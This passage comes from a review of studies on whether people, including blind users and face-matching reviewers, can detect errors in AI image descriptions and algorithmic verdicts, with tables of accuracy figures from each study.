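Withholding or ruining the image shows what a model does without evidence, but most users send a real picture of what they are asking about. Models have become much better at describing such pictures. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) collected one-sentence descriptions of 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations from nine models released between 2017 and 2025. The 2017 model mentioned a frisbee in a scene that had none. The five most recent models, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, invented very few objects, and their descriptions were about as good as the best human ones. These models did similarly well on another 100 images that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the film stills.

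A one-sentence description, however, gives a model few chances to make an error, and the prompt told the models to leave out objects that did not help to explain the scene. The study also defined hallucination narrowly. When an earlier Gemini model mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun, the study counted this as a recognition error rather than a hallucination, because the lamp was a real object. Someone who had only the text would still have read about a gun that didn't exist. The recent models also made few recognition errors, but 200 images is a small sample for estimating how often a rare error occurs.

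Photographs taken by blind people are harder for models to describe. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to name the product, brand and variety in 1,859 pictures of household products from a collection of photographs by blind people. The researchers, who are all sighted, could identify every product. They graded all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows the percentage of correct captions.

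| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98 | 96 | 86 | 87 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78 | 79 | 50 | 52 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84 | 76 | 56 | 50 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89 | 87 | 71 | 35 |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 64 | 65 | 27 | 16 |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 75 | 72 | 44 | 36 |

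GPT-4.1 made errors on about 1 in 66 clear photographs and 1 in 4 flawed ones. The real error rate on flawed photographs may be higher, because the researchers left out photographs that they could not identify themselves. They also chose the clear and flawed photographs separately, so the two rates cannot be combined into an error rate for daily use.

Some of the wrong captions were only incomplete, such as one that named a brand of sweets but not the variety. A user who wants to know the variety will notice that it's missing. Others described the wrong product in detail. Given a blurred photograph of a can of kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, with a blue Dole logo and a picture of strawberries on the label. Checking with another model would not always have helped. Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified a badly framed 12-pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi, and GPT-4.1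 identified it as Dr Pepper. Occasionally the caption contained a clue to the error. Gemini attributed a box of granola bars to Quaker, but added that the box had the words "SELECT CHOICE" on it, which was the actual brand.

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States in March 2025, all of them regular users of AI image descriptions. More than 45 percent mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medication labels, although several of the tools warn against it. Respondents said missing information was the most frequent kind of error and completely made-up captions the least frequent. The survey probably understates how often captions contain invented details, because people can report only the errors they notice, and more than half of respondents checked product descriptions with a sighted person rarely, very rarely or never. One respondent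 became suspicious and called the pharmacy only because the prescriptions were taking too long to finish.

### Declining to answer

A model could spare the user much of this by abstaining, or declining to answer, when the image does not contain enough information. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, describes a study that researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University presented in 2025. They surveyed 106 people about what they needed from a visual assistant and used the answers to build five tests, covering tasks such as reading Braille and understanding short videos. Some questions deliberately had no answer in the image or video. The 13 open models they tested did well on simple questions with clear images but could not reliably abstain when there was too little evidence. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, says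 that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". If that holds generally, users who treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy will be misled most often on the hardest questions.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that reduced unsupported answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent across ten models. The trained models no longer invented anything for blank images, and their remaining errors were mostly on wrong images from the right field, such as a different patient's scan. The training also made them refuse to answer some questions about good images.

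Asking the model to judge first whether the image fits the question also helps, if the model is good enough. Miah and colleagues found that with such a prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 15 percent of the bad pairs, GPT-5.4 accepted 24 percent, and Llama-3.2-11B still accepted 79 percent. Their accuracy figures imply that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each rejected at most 3 percent of the good pairs.

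Miah and colleagues' own detector is a separate program that compares the image with the question before the model answers. It let through only 10 percent of the bad pairs but, by the same arithmetic, may have rejected as many as 36 percent of the good ones. Its main score was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from a different one, a mix-up that a reader of the report could not detect.

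For a blind user, each needless refusal means taking another photograph. Nearly half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed already needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted about a product, and most needed two or three photographs. When the tool rejected a photograph, only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why. One said that calling a photograph bad was not enough, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

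## Experiments with everyday pictures, visible and hidden

A model's wording rarely reveals its errors, but people who can see the picture can check the model's claims against it. To test whether they do, researchers have shown people pictures of meals, birds, maps and street scenes along with AI claims, including some known to be wrong. In other experiments, researchers hid the picture, which put participants in roughly the position of a blind user, and gave them something else to judge the claims by.

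### Advice about a visible meal

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each time from about ten options. In most conditions a simulated AI gave advice. On a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, such as potatoes, and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

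Participants could have spotted the error, because the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and the main one was missing. On these questions, people without AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once found it only 8 percent of the time, and followed the AI 64 percent of the time. The explanation gave the carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste, which had no bearing on whether the AI had missed something.

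The researchers also tried three "cognitive forcing functions," designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. In one, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time and followed the AI 48 percent of the time. They still did much worse than people working alone. The three designs did not differ significantly.

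The benefit almost disappears in the total score. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with the forcing designs, 56 percent with immediate advice and 42 percent without AI. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, people succeeded about 67 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 72 percent with immediate advice. The gap may be chance, or thinking first may have led people to reject some good advice. The forcing designs therefore make the most sense when accepting a wrong claim does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

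Users may not welcome the forcing designs, which participants rated as more complex. Participants who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a developer who chooses a design by user ratings might pick one that leads people to accept more wrong advice. The forcing designs helped people find the overlooked ingredient whether or not they enjoyed demanding mental work, but only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at completing the whole swap.

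### Explanations drawn on the image

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that refer to the picture itself, unlike those in the meal experiment, which concerned nutrition. It involved 950 people in 19 small studies. Two of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps of the image. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the image to patches of earlier photographs, for instance one wing to another. Participants saw a photograph and an explanation, but no name for the bird or object, and judged whether the classification was right. The table shows the percentage of classifications they believed.

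| Pictures and explanation | Right classifications believed | Wrong classifications believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72 | 67 |
| Birds, BagNet | 76 | 58 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73 | 54 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66 | 63 |
| Everyday objects, Grad-CAM | 71 | 55 |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 66 | 64 |

People believed more than half of the wrong classifications with every method. The study had no group without explanations, because the screen showed no names and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some of the belief may therefore come from a general tendency to say yes.

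A second task avoids that problem. Participants saw four possible classifications of one photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With Grad-CAM heat maps on bird photographs, participants chose correctly 71 percent of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly and 26 percent when it had not. When the model was wrong, they could still identify its choice 54 percent of the time. The heat maps evidently conveyed more about which answer the model gave than about whether it was right.

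*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the models' similarity values and did not follow the steps by which prototype models reach a classification. This objection applies to the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not to those for heat maps. A more general limit is that Kim and colleagues chose birds because non-experts find the species hard to tell apart, so participants could check little against the photograph itself. An experienced birdwatcher who knew the proposed species could check it without the heat map, for example by looking at the beak.

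Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be about 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 11 points for high-risk uses, before they would switch to it.

### Sentences and boxes

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a photograph for six seconds, removed it, and then displayed an AI-written sentence about it one word at a time. Participants judged 84 percent of the sentences correctly. They caught 86 percent of false attributes (such as a wrong count), 89 percent of invented objects and 91 percent of false relations between objects, although these differences could be due to chance. It can be inferred from these figures that they also rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences.

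This test made errors fairly easy to catch, except that participants had to remember the picture. Half of the sentences were false, the researchers had picked false ones with clear errors, and participants knew they would have to judge each sentence. Pang and colleagues let their volunteers look at the picture throughout, but still classed 219 of the 570 false statements in their April dataset as ones that people often missed or were slow to find. Their prompt had forbidden the model to call a detail unclear, which encouraged it to guess about fine details.

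Zhu and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain. False words produced a stronger response than accurate words, starting within about a tenth of a second, but only when people caught the error. People who miss a false detail may therefore feel no doubt that would make them look again.

A box drawn on an image could help people check a claim by showing them where to look. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 92 students, using a browser extension that links statements in an AI's answer to evidence on a web page. The extension highlights text and draws boxes and arrows on maps, charts and photographs. Each student checked four answers with these aids and four without. The aids raised the share of correct judgements from 65 to 77 percent overall, and from 63 to 74 percent where the evidence was visual.

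The aids helped more with right answers than with wrong ones. As with the box around a supposed gun, a mark can be more useful for confirming a claim than for refuting one. With the aids, students confirmed 86 percent of the right answers, compared with 71 percent without them, and took 71 seconds instead of 82. They caught 70 percent of the wrong answers with the aids and 60 percent without, but saved no time.

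These results pool text and pictures, so they don't show how many wrong claims about pictures the boxes exposed. The comparison may also overstate how much the boxes helped, because some of the gain could come from seeing the evidence at all rather than from having it marked. Without the aids, 15 percent of students said they could not confirm what the AI had done, and one complained that they could not see the information on the page.

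The AI's box can itself be wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the student tasks, 70 percent of the evidence it chose on single pages matched human annotators' choices, compared with 47 percent on tasks with several steps. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports a small study in which people judged 73 percent of another model's highlighted regions correct. They rated the highlights 3.8 out of 5 for helpfulness when the region was right and 2.3 when it was wrong, so they evidently noticed some of the errors.

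Other errors would be harder to notice. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026), when a small model boxed the wrong object, the box covered another labelled object 81 percent of the time. A neat box around the wrong jar looks as deliberate as one around the right jar. In contrast, *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) reports preliminary results in which open models tended to give the correct answer but point to the wrong part of the image. A sighted helper who checked only the marked region might reject a correct answer.

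*HoT* (2025) reports that, on text tasks, highlighted evidence can also increase people's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. The students using PageGuide caught more wrong answers with highlights, so this effect does not always outweigh the benefit of highlighting. But half of the answers they saw were wrong. Someone using a more accurate assistant would see fewer errors and, if the prevalence effect applies here too, might miss a larger share of them.

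### Judging an answer without the picture

A box doesn't help a user who cannot see it. He and colleagues, whose example of a model answering "noon" appeared earlier, looked for information that might help such a user decide what to believe.

When people couldn't see the image, reading an AI's explanation made them more willing to judge its answer but gave them little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment, people saw a question and an AI's answer but no image, and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. In seven versions of this experiment with everyday photographs, 63 to 86 percent of the responses were "unsure". After participants read the AI's explanation, only 17 to 38 percent were, but those who judged the answer correct or incorrect were right only 55 to 64 percent of the time.

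He and colleagues therefore added two scores to the explanation. The first, visual fidelity, measures how many of its details a second AI can confirm in the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into *K* yes-or-no questions about visible details, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail, and then answers them from the image:

visual fidelity = (number of "yes" answers) / *K*

The second score, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. Software hides the possible answers wherever they occur in the explanation. Another model then estimates *P*ⱼ, the probability that the remaining text implies possible answer *j*. If answer 0 is the one that the AI gave, then

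contrastiveness = *P*₀ / (sum of *P*ⱼ over all possible answers)

The combined score that worked best is the product of the two.

In the clock example, the possible answers were morning, noon, afternoon and dawn, and the correct answer was afternoon. The explanation for "noon" had a visual fidelity of 0.50, meaning GPT-4o confirmed half of its details. It might have confirmed the clock but rejected the claim that the shadows showed the sun at its peak. The explanation implied noon with a probability of 0.98 and afternoon with 0.72, because a clock with no stated time fits afternoon nearly as well as noon. Morning and dawn had about 0.01 each, inferred from the reported total, so contrastiveness was 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.285, low enough to warn a user against the explanation despite its fluency. The same explanation scored between 0.88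 and 1.00 on three older measures that use only the text.

To test the scores, the researchers took 100 questions about everyday photographs, half of which the older model LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. In each condition, 30 sighted people judged ten answers each, giving 300 judgements. They saw the question, answer and explanation but never the image, and they earned 10 cents for each right judgement and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. One group saw the explanation without a score, one saw it with a random number presented as the AI's confidence, and others saw it with one or both scores. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

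| Judgement | Explanation only | Random number | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers believed | 91 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 44 | 50 | 69 |
| Right answers believed | 118 | 104 | 122 |
| Right answers rejected | 21 | 27 | 13 |
| Unsure | 26 | 43 | 28 |

The combined score raised accuracy from 59.1 to 70.2 percent and cut the share of wrong answers that people believed from 60.7 to 45.3 percent. The paper calls this second measure over-reliance and defines it as a share of all interactions, but its reported rates match a share of the 150 wrong answers. The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" responses. Counting these as failures would give 54 and 64 percent, a similar gain. For a blind user, though, "unsure" may be the most useful response if it leads them to ask someone.

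The random number alone cut belief in wrong answers by 10 points, about two thirds of the drop with the real score. But it barely changed accuracy, because people also believed fewer right answers. In signal detection terms, it made them more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the real score, they rejected many more wrong answers and believed slightly more right ones.

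The other results were weaker. On the same photographs, visual fidelity alone raised accuracy to 62.9 percent and contrastiveness alone to 64.1 percent. On questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, the researchers tested only visual fidelity. Showing it as a number raised accuracy from 59.4 to 64.7 percent, and listing which details the second AI had and had not confirmed raised it to 69.1 percent. A blind user could also use such a list to decide which detail to ask a sighted person about.

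Contrastiveness would be difficult to use in a real app because it needs a list of possible answers, like the one in a multiple-choice question, and someone asking "what is in this bottle?" doesn't provide one. For open questions, the researchers showed GPT-4o the correct answer and had it invent plausible wrong ones, but an app would not have the correct answer to show.

Both scores also depend on the AI that does the checking. In a sample of GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers, experts judged 95 percent to be correct. But GPT-4o is much stronger than LLaVA-1.5. On a larger set of 500 questions about everyday photographs, GPT-4o answered 91 percent correctly and LLaVA-1.5 70 percent. A user with access to GPT-4o would probably do better to ask it the original question directly.

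The best model available is harder to check. When GPT-4o checked explanations of its own answers to those 500 questions, visual fidelity averaged only 0.085 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.181 when it checked LLaVA-1.5. On blind people's photographs, the combined score was slightly higher for the GPT-4o answers marked wrong than for those marked right. Marking errors explain part of that. An expert reviewed 20 GPT-4o answers that had been marked wrong despite high visual fidelity and found 12 of them acceptable. For LLaVA-1.5, 17 of 20 such answers were in fact wrong, so an explanation can describe the image accurately and still support the wrong conclusion.

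### Comparing several descriptions

Blind users often run a picture through more than one app to see whether the descriptions match. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that makes this comparison in one step. It collects three descriptions from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro then breaks the nine descriptions into single claims, groups those on the same subject and merges them into one text that keeps the alternatives, such as a table top of "marble or glass or wood". A shorter summary lists where the models' descriptions agreed, where they disagreed and which details came from only one model.

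Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the tool on nine difficult pictures, including a medicine bottle, a map and a chart. Each person saw three pictures with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged text and summary. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. The researchers then checked the flagged claims against the images.

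| Result | Single description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims rightly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged text and summary as with a single description. But nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. The paper does not report how many errors each version contained, so the share that participants caught is unknown. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 78 percent of the flags were justified with a single description and 88 percent with the merged text and summary.

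The lower reliability ratings were probably appropriate for these pictures, which the researchers had chosen because models were likely to describe them differently. The experiment did not include easy pictures, so it cannot show whether users would still trust the models' descriptions when those descriptions are reliable.

When people saw only one description, they flagged 24 claims, 13 because details were missing and 5 because the wording was tentative. One participant judged the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", though that description was among those with the most factual errors. When people saw several descriptions, almost all their flags were for inconsistencies.

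Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Thirteen said the full list was too much to process, since a screen reader presents it in sequence and the listener has to remember the earlier descriptions. The summary saves that effort, but its user depends on another AI to report the disagreements correctly. Participants differed on how they wanted to hear a claim's level of support. Five preferred to know which models had made the claim, four preferred a percentage, four wanted no indication and two liked phrases such as "well-supported".

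One participant said that she "feels pretty secure" about the points on which the models agreed. How secure she should feel depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose three models each misread a medicine dose 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 1 case in 1,000, and at most 1 unanimous answer in about 730 is wrong. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as glare that makes 100 look like 200, which leads all three to report the same wrong dose. About 1 unanimous answer in 17 is then wrong, even though each model is as accurate as before. Unanimous answers are still more reliable than a single model's answer, which is wrong 1 time in 10, but much less reliable than they would be if the errors were independent.

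Different models can make the same error, as when three identified a Sprite Zero as Pepsi. Repeated answers from one model provide even less evidence than agreement between different models, so Chen and colleagues' nine descriptions should not count as nine independent pieces of evidence.

Disagreement can mislead users too. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. But disagreement can also help a user find something he can check without sight. Another participant said that if the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, he could feel the bottle to find out which was wrong. He would then have a reason to distrust that model, but he still wouldn't know whether the others had read the dose correctly.

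## Experiments on matching faces with an algorithm's verdict

Someone reviewing a face recognition result can see the picture, unlike a blind user. In a police search, software turns the face in the probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera, into a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). It compares this list with the lists for every photograph in a database, and the reviewer decides whether any of the candidates the software returns is the person in the probe image. At an airport gate, the software compares only the traveller's face and the passport photograph, and reports a match if their similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also more genuine travellers. Most experiments use single pairs, so they are closer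 to passport control than to police work.

Almost anyone can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but strangers are much harder to recognise. Lighting, camera angle and age all change how a face looks, and a reviewer who has never met the person can't easily tell whether two photographs differ for these reasons or because they show different people. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard tests of untrained people. In one, 300 people judged 89.9 percent of pairs correctly, but the photographs were clear and frontal, and both pictures of the same person came from a single session. In the other, 60 people were right 66 percent of the time when comparing passport-style photographs with student ID photographs taken months apart. Job experience doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In a study cited by Carragher and Hancock, passport officers averaged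 the same as untrained people, and individual officers ranged from 57 to 95 percent.

A database search makes the reviewer's task even harder. If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the person in the probe to fool a reviewer, a stranger picked at random would almost never fool her. But a database of 10 million people would contain about 100 such look-alikes, and the software would put them at the top of her list. If the person in the probe is not in the database, everyone on the list is a look-alike.

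### Choosing from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people with lists of eight faces that commercial software had picked from a database of millions. According to Carragher and Hancock, participants found the right person in 45 percent of the lists that included that person, and rejected all eight faces in 45 percent of the lists that did not. Passport staff who used such software daily were wrong on more than half of the lists, and so were students. Heyer and colleagues (2018) found that novices and professional reviewers both made more errors as lists grew longer. Police lists can be far longer. Merino and colleagues report that two programs returned 243 candidates each in a Michigan search that led to a wrongful arrest.

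Many systems also show a score or personal details beside each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether these affect how reviewers judge the faces. They asked 149 American adults to compare real surveillance images of two robbery suspects with three candidates each, and to pick the culprit or "none of them". All the candidates were look-alikes from the internet and presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" in one search and a short biography in the other.

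| Detail shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating out of 7 | Share of identifications (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5 |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8 |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6 |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2 |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2 |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6 |

A high score led participants to rate a face as more like the culprit's but did not make them more likely to pick it. A criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings, but the man who had one received half of the identifications. Even the man whose time in prison gave him a perfect alibi received a quarter. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed he had been in prison but not when. In the search with scores, 74 percent of participants identified an innocent man, compared with 57 percent in the search with biographies.

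The candidate with the score of 98 always came first, so position may explain part of the effect. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment by Dror and colleagues (2012) in which fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top of a secretly shuffled list. The faces were also all White in the search with scores and all Black in the one with biographies, so the type of information may not explain the difference between the two searches. Inattention probably weakened the effects, since only 14 percent of participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item test of whether they had paid attention.

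### One pair and one verdict

Experiments with single pairs of faces can separate the influence of a verdict from that of a ranking or a biography. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs on paper. They analysed the answers of the 343 who had correctly judged two additional pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest.

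When the faces of two different people were labelled "same", volunteers wrongly declared a match 25 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the label was "different". They recognised 72 percent of true matches labelled "same" and 66 percent of those labelled "different". The label shifted their threshold for declaring a match (their criterion) but did not reliably change their ability to tell matches from non-matches (their discriminability). They were evidently still comparing the faces, but needed less evidence to agree with the label than to disagree with it. The average rating moved by only 0.39 points on the seven-point scale of certainty, although Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step, which is true near the middle of the scale.

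Labels from humans and computers had nearly identical effects, even though volunteers expressed more distrust of humans. Of those asked about other people's ability to identify someone, 18 percent distrusted it, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computers. Following the labels did not change overall accuracy, because they were wrong as often as they were right. If a system is right most of the time, the same tendency to follow its verdict should make people more accurate.

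Carragher and Hancock found this in five experiments with British volunteers. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 with a simulated system's verdict on the screen. A real algorithm had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers had to add errors, mostly by reversing the verdicts on pairs close to its threshold. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
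|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate, verdict only | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Very accurate, verdict and similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Accurate, and people knew how accurate | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Accurate, but people did not know how accurate | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| Poor, and people knew how poor | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Poor, but people did not know how poor | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
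| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |

With every accurate system, people did better than they had alone but worse than the system. Those in the first row knew the system's accuracy and would have made only 2 errors in 84 pairs by always agreeing with it, but they made an average of 14. Even if they corrected neither of the system's errors, they must have overruled about 12 of its correct verdicts.

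People were also poor at finding the system's errors. In the first experiment, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and 15 points on pairs showing two different people, although these figures come from only four pairs. The researchers expected people to do better when the errors were obvious, so they made one system fail only on pairs that at least 89 percent of people had judged correctly without help. Wrong verdicts still made people less accurate on those pairs, and the group as a whole did worse than the system.

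The results for the poor system are more encouraging. People largely resisted its bad advice, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They evidently got some sense of how good the system was overall, though they had little idea which of its verdicts were wrong.

Some people use such a system much better than others. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people with a system that was right 95 percent of the time. Those who trusted automation more, relative to their confidence in themselves, gained more from its help. The average person still did worse than the system, but a few reached 100 percent by accepting every correct verdict and reversing every wrong one. Trust helped here because the system was much better than most of the volunteers, but it would be harmful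 with a system worse than its reviewer.

### Rare impostors and similarity scores

In these experiments half of the pairs showed two different people, but very few travellers carry someone else's passport. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people working without AI missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only 10 percent were. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, added an algorithm to the task at this lower, more realistic rate. Volunteers from London judged 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of which were mismatched. They rated each pair first without the algorithm's output and then with it. The algorithm made no errors on these faces, and the volunteers knew that its accuracy on similar tests was above 99.9 percent.

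One group of 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody reached the 100 percent they would have scored by always agreeing with the algorithm. But the people who saw only verdicts became more inclined to say "match", which makes an impostor more likely to get through. They also changed their confidence about equally on every pair, whereas people who saw scores changed it less when the score was close to the threshold.

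Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score. Their evidence for this is limited, because they ran the two versions as consecutive experiments instead of assigning people to them at random. Because the algorithm was always right, the experiments also could not show whether a score helps people catch its errors.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used verdicts from a real algorithm, Facenet, including its errors. Facenet was right on 92.9 percent of the face pairs. In one of the paper's three experiments, 75 people judged some pairs with only a verdict and others with a verdict and a similarity percentage. Adding the percentage raised accuracy by about 1 point, and it helped only when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though the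 difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was 29 points lower when the verdict was wrong than when it was right.

The percentage could have helped people spot errors, because most of the wrong verdicts had scores close to the cut-off, but it mainly made people surer of their answers. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score on its own makes people weigh the evidence, while a score next to a verdict makes the verdict more convincing. That would explain why their results differ from the London study's, but neither study compared the two formats directly.

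The other experiments varied the algorithm's stated accuracy and the share of mismatched faces. In the first, 94 students used what they thought were three algorithms, one described as 95 percent accurate, one as 70 percent accurate, and one with no stated accuracy. All three were Facenet. The students did best when they had no accuracy figure, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. The students' accuracy was again much lower, by 19 points, when the algorithm's verdict was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the pairs an algorithm gets wrong are also hard for people.

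In the condition with no accuracy figure, 40 of the 94 students scored higher than the algorithm. But 30 did so with no help, so many of those 40 may have scored well because they were good at matching these fairly easy faces, not because they worked well with the algorithm. In the remaining experiment, 78 people became more inclined to say "match" when mismatches were rare, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that rare mismatches don't reduce accuracy, because the block with the fewest mismatches contained only two.

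### Small faces and short looks

All of these studies used reasonably clear photographs. Merino and colleagues tested how small a face can be before people can no longer match it. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of police mugshots, without an algorithm's verdict. One picture in each pair was sharp, with about 100 pixels between the pupils. The researchers had shrunk the other and enlarged it again, leaving 5 to 30 pixels' worth of detail between the pupils. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably not" or "no". The researchers also ran a face recognition algorithm, ArcFace, on the same pairs.

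| Pixels between the pupils | People correct (percent) | People's certainty (percent) | ArcFace correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2 | 79.3 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| 15 | 58.3 | 78.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 70.7 | 26.6 |

People's accuracy fell by almost half from the top of the table to the bottom, while their certainty hardly changed. The certainty figure gives a plain "yes" or "no" full weight, a "probably" half and an "unsure" none, rather than averaging stated confidence. The accuracy figure appears to count "unsure" as wrong, so 35.9 percent does not necessarily mean that people did worse than chance. The certainty figure implies that at most 29.3 percent of the answers at 5 pixels were "unsure", so the other answers were right at most 51 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. At 10 pixels, answers other than "unsure"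 may have been right as often as 66 percent of the time.

The result at 10 pixels matters most for human review, because ArcFace was still right on 95 percent of the pairs but people could do little to check it. A reviewer who overrules the algorithm at this resolution will usually be wrong, and her agreement adds almost no evidence. Real footage is likely to be harder for both people and the algorithm, since the test used well-lit, front-facing mugshots, while security cameras also produce blur, shadow and odd angles.

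Limited time has a similar effect. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave their own answer, saw a verdict from a system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answered again. The verdict helped most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, but they still did worse than the system on average, and wrong verdicts lowered their accuracy at every duration. The faces disappeared before the verdict came up, so participants had to choose between the system's answer and their memory. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found no significant effect of time pressure.

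### Examiners and pooled judgements

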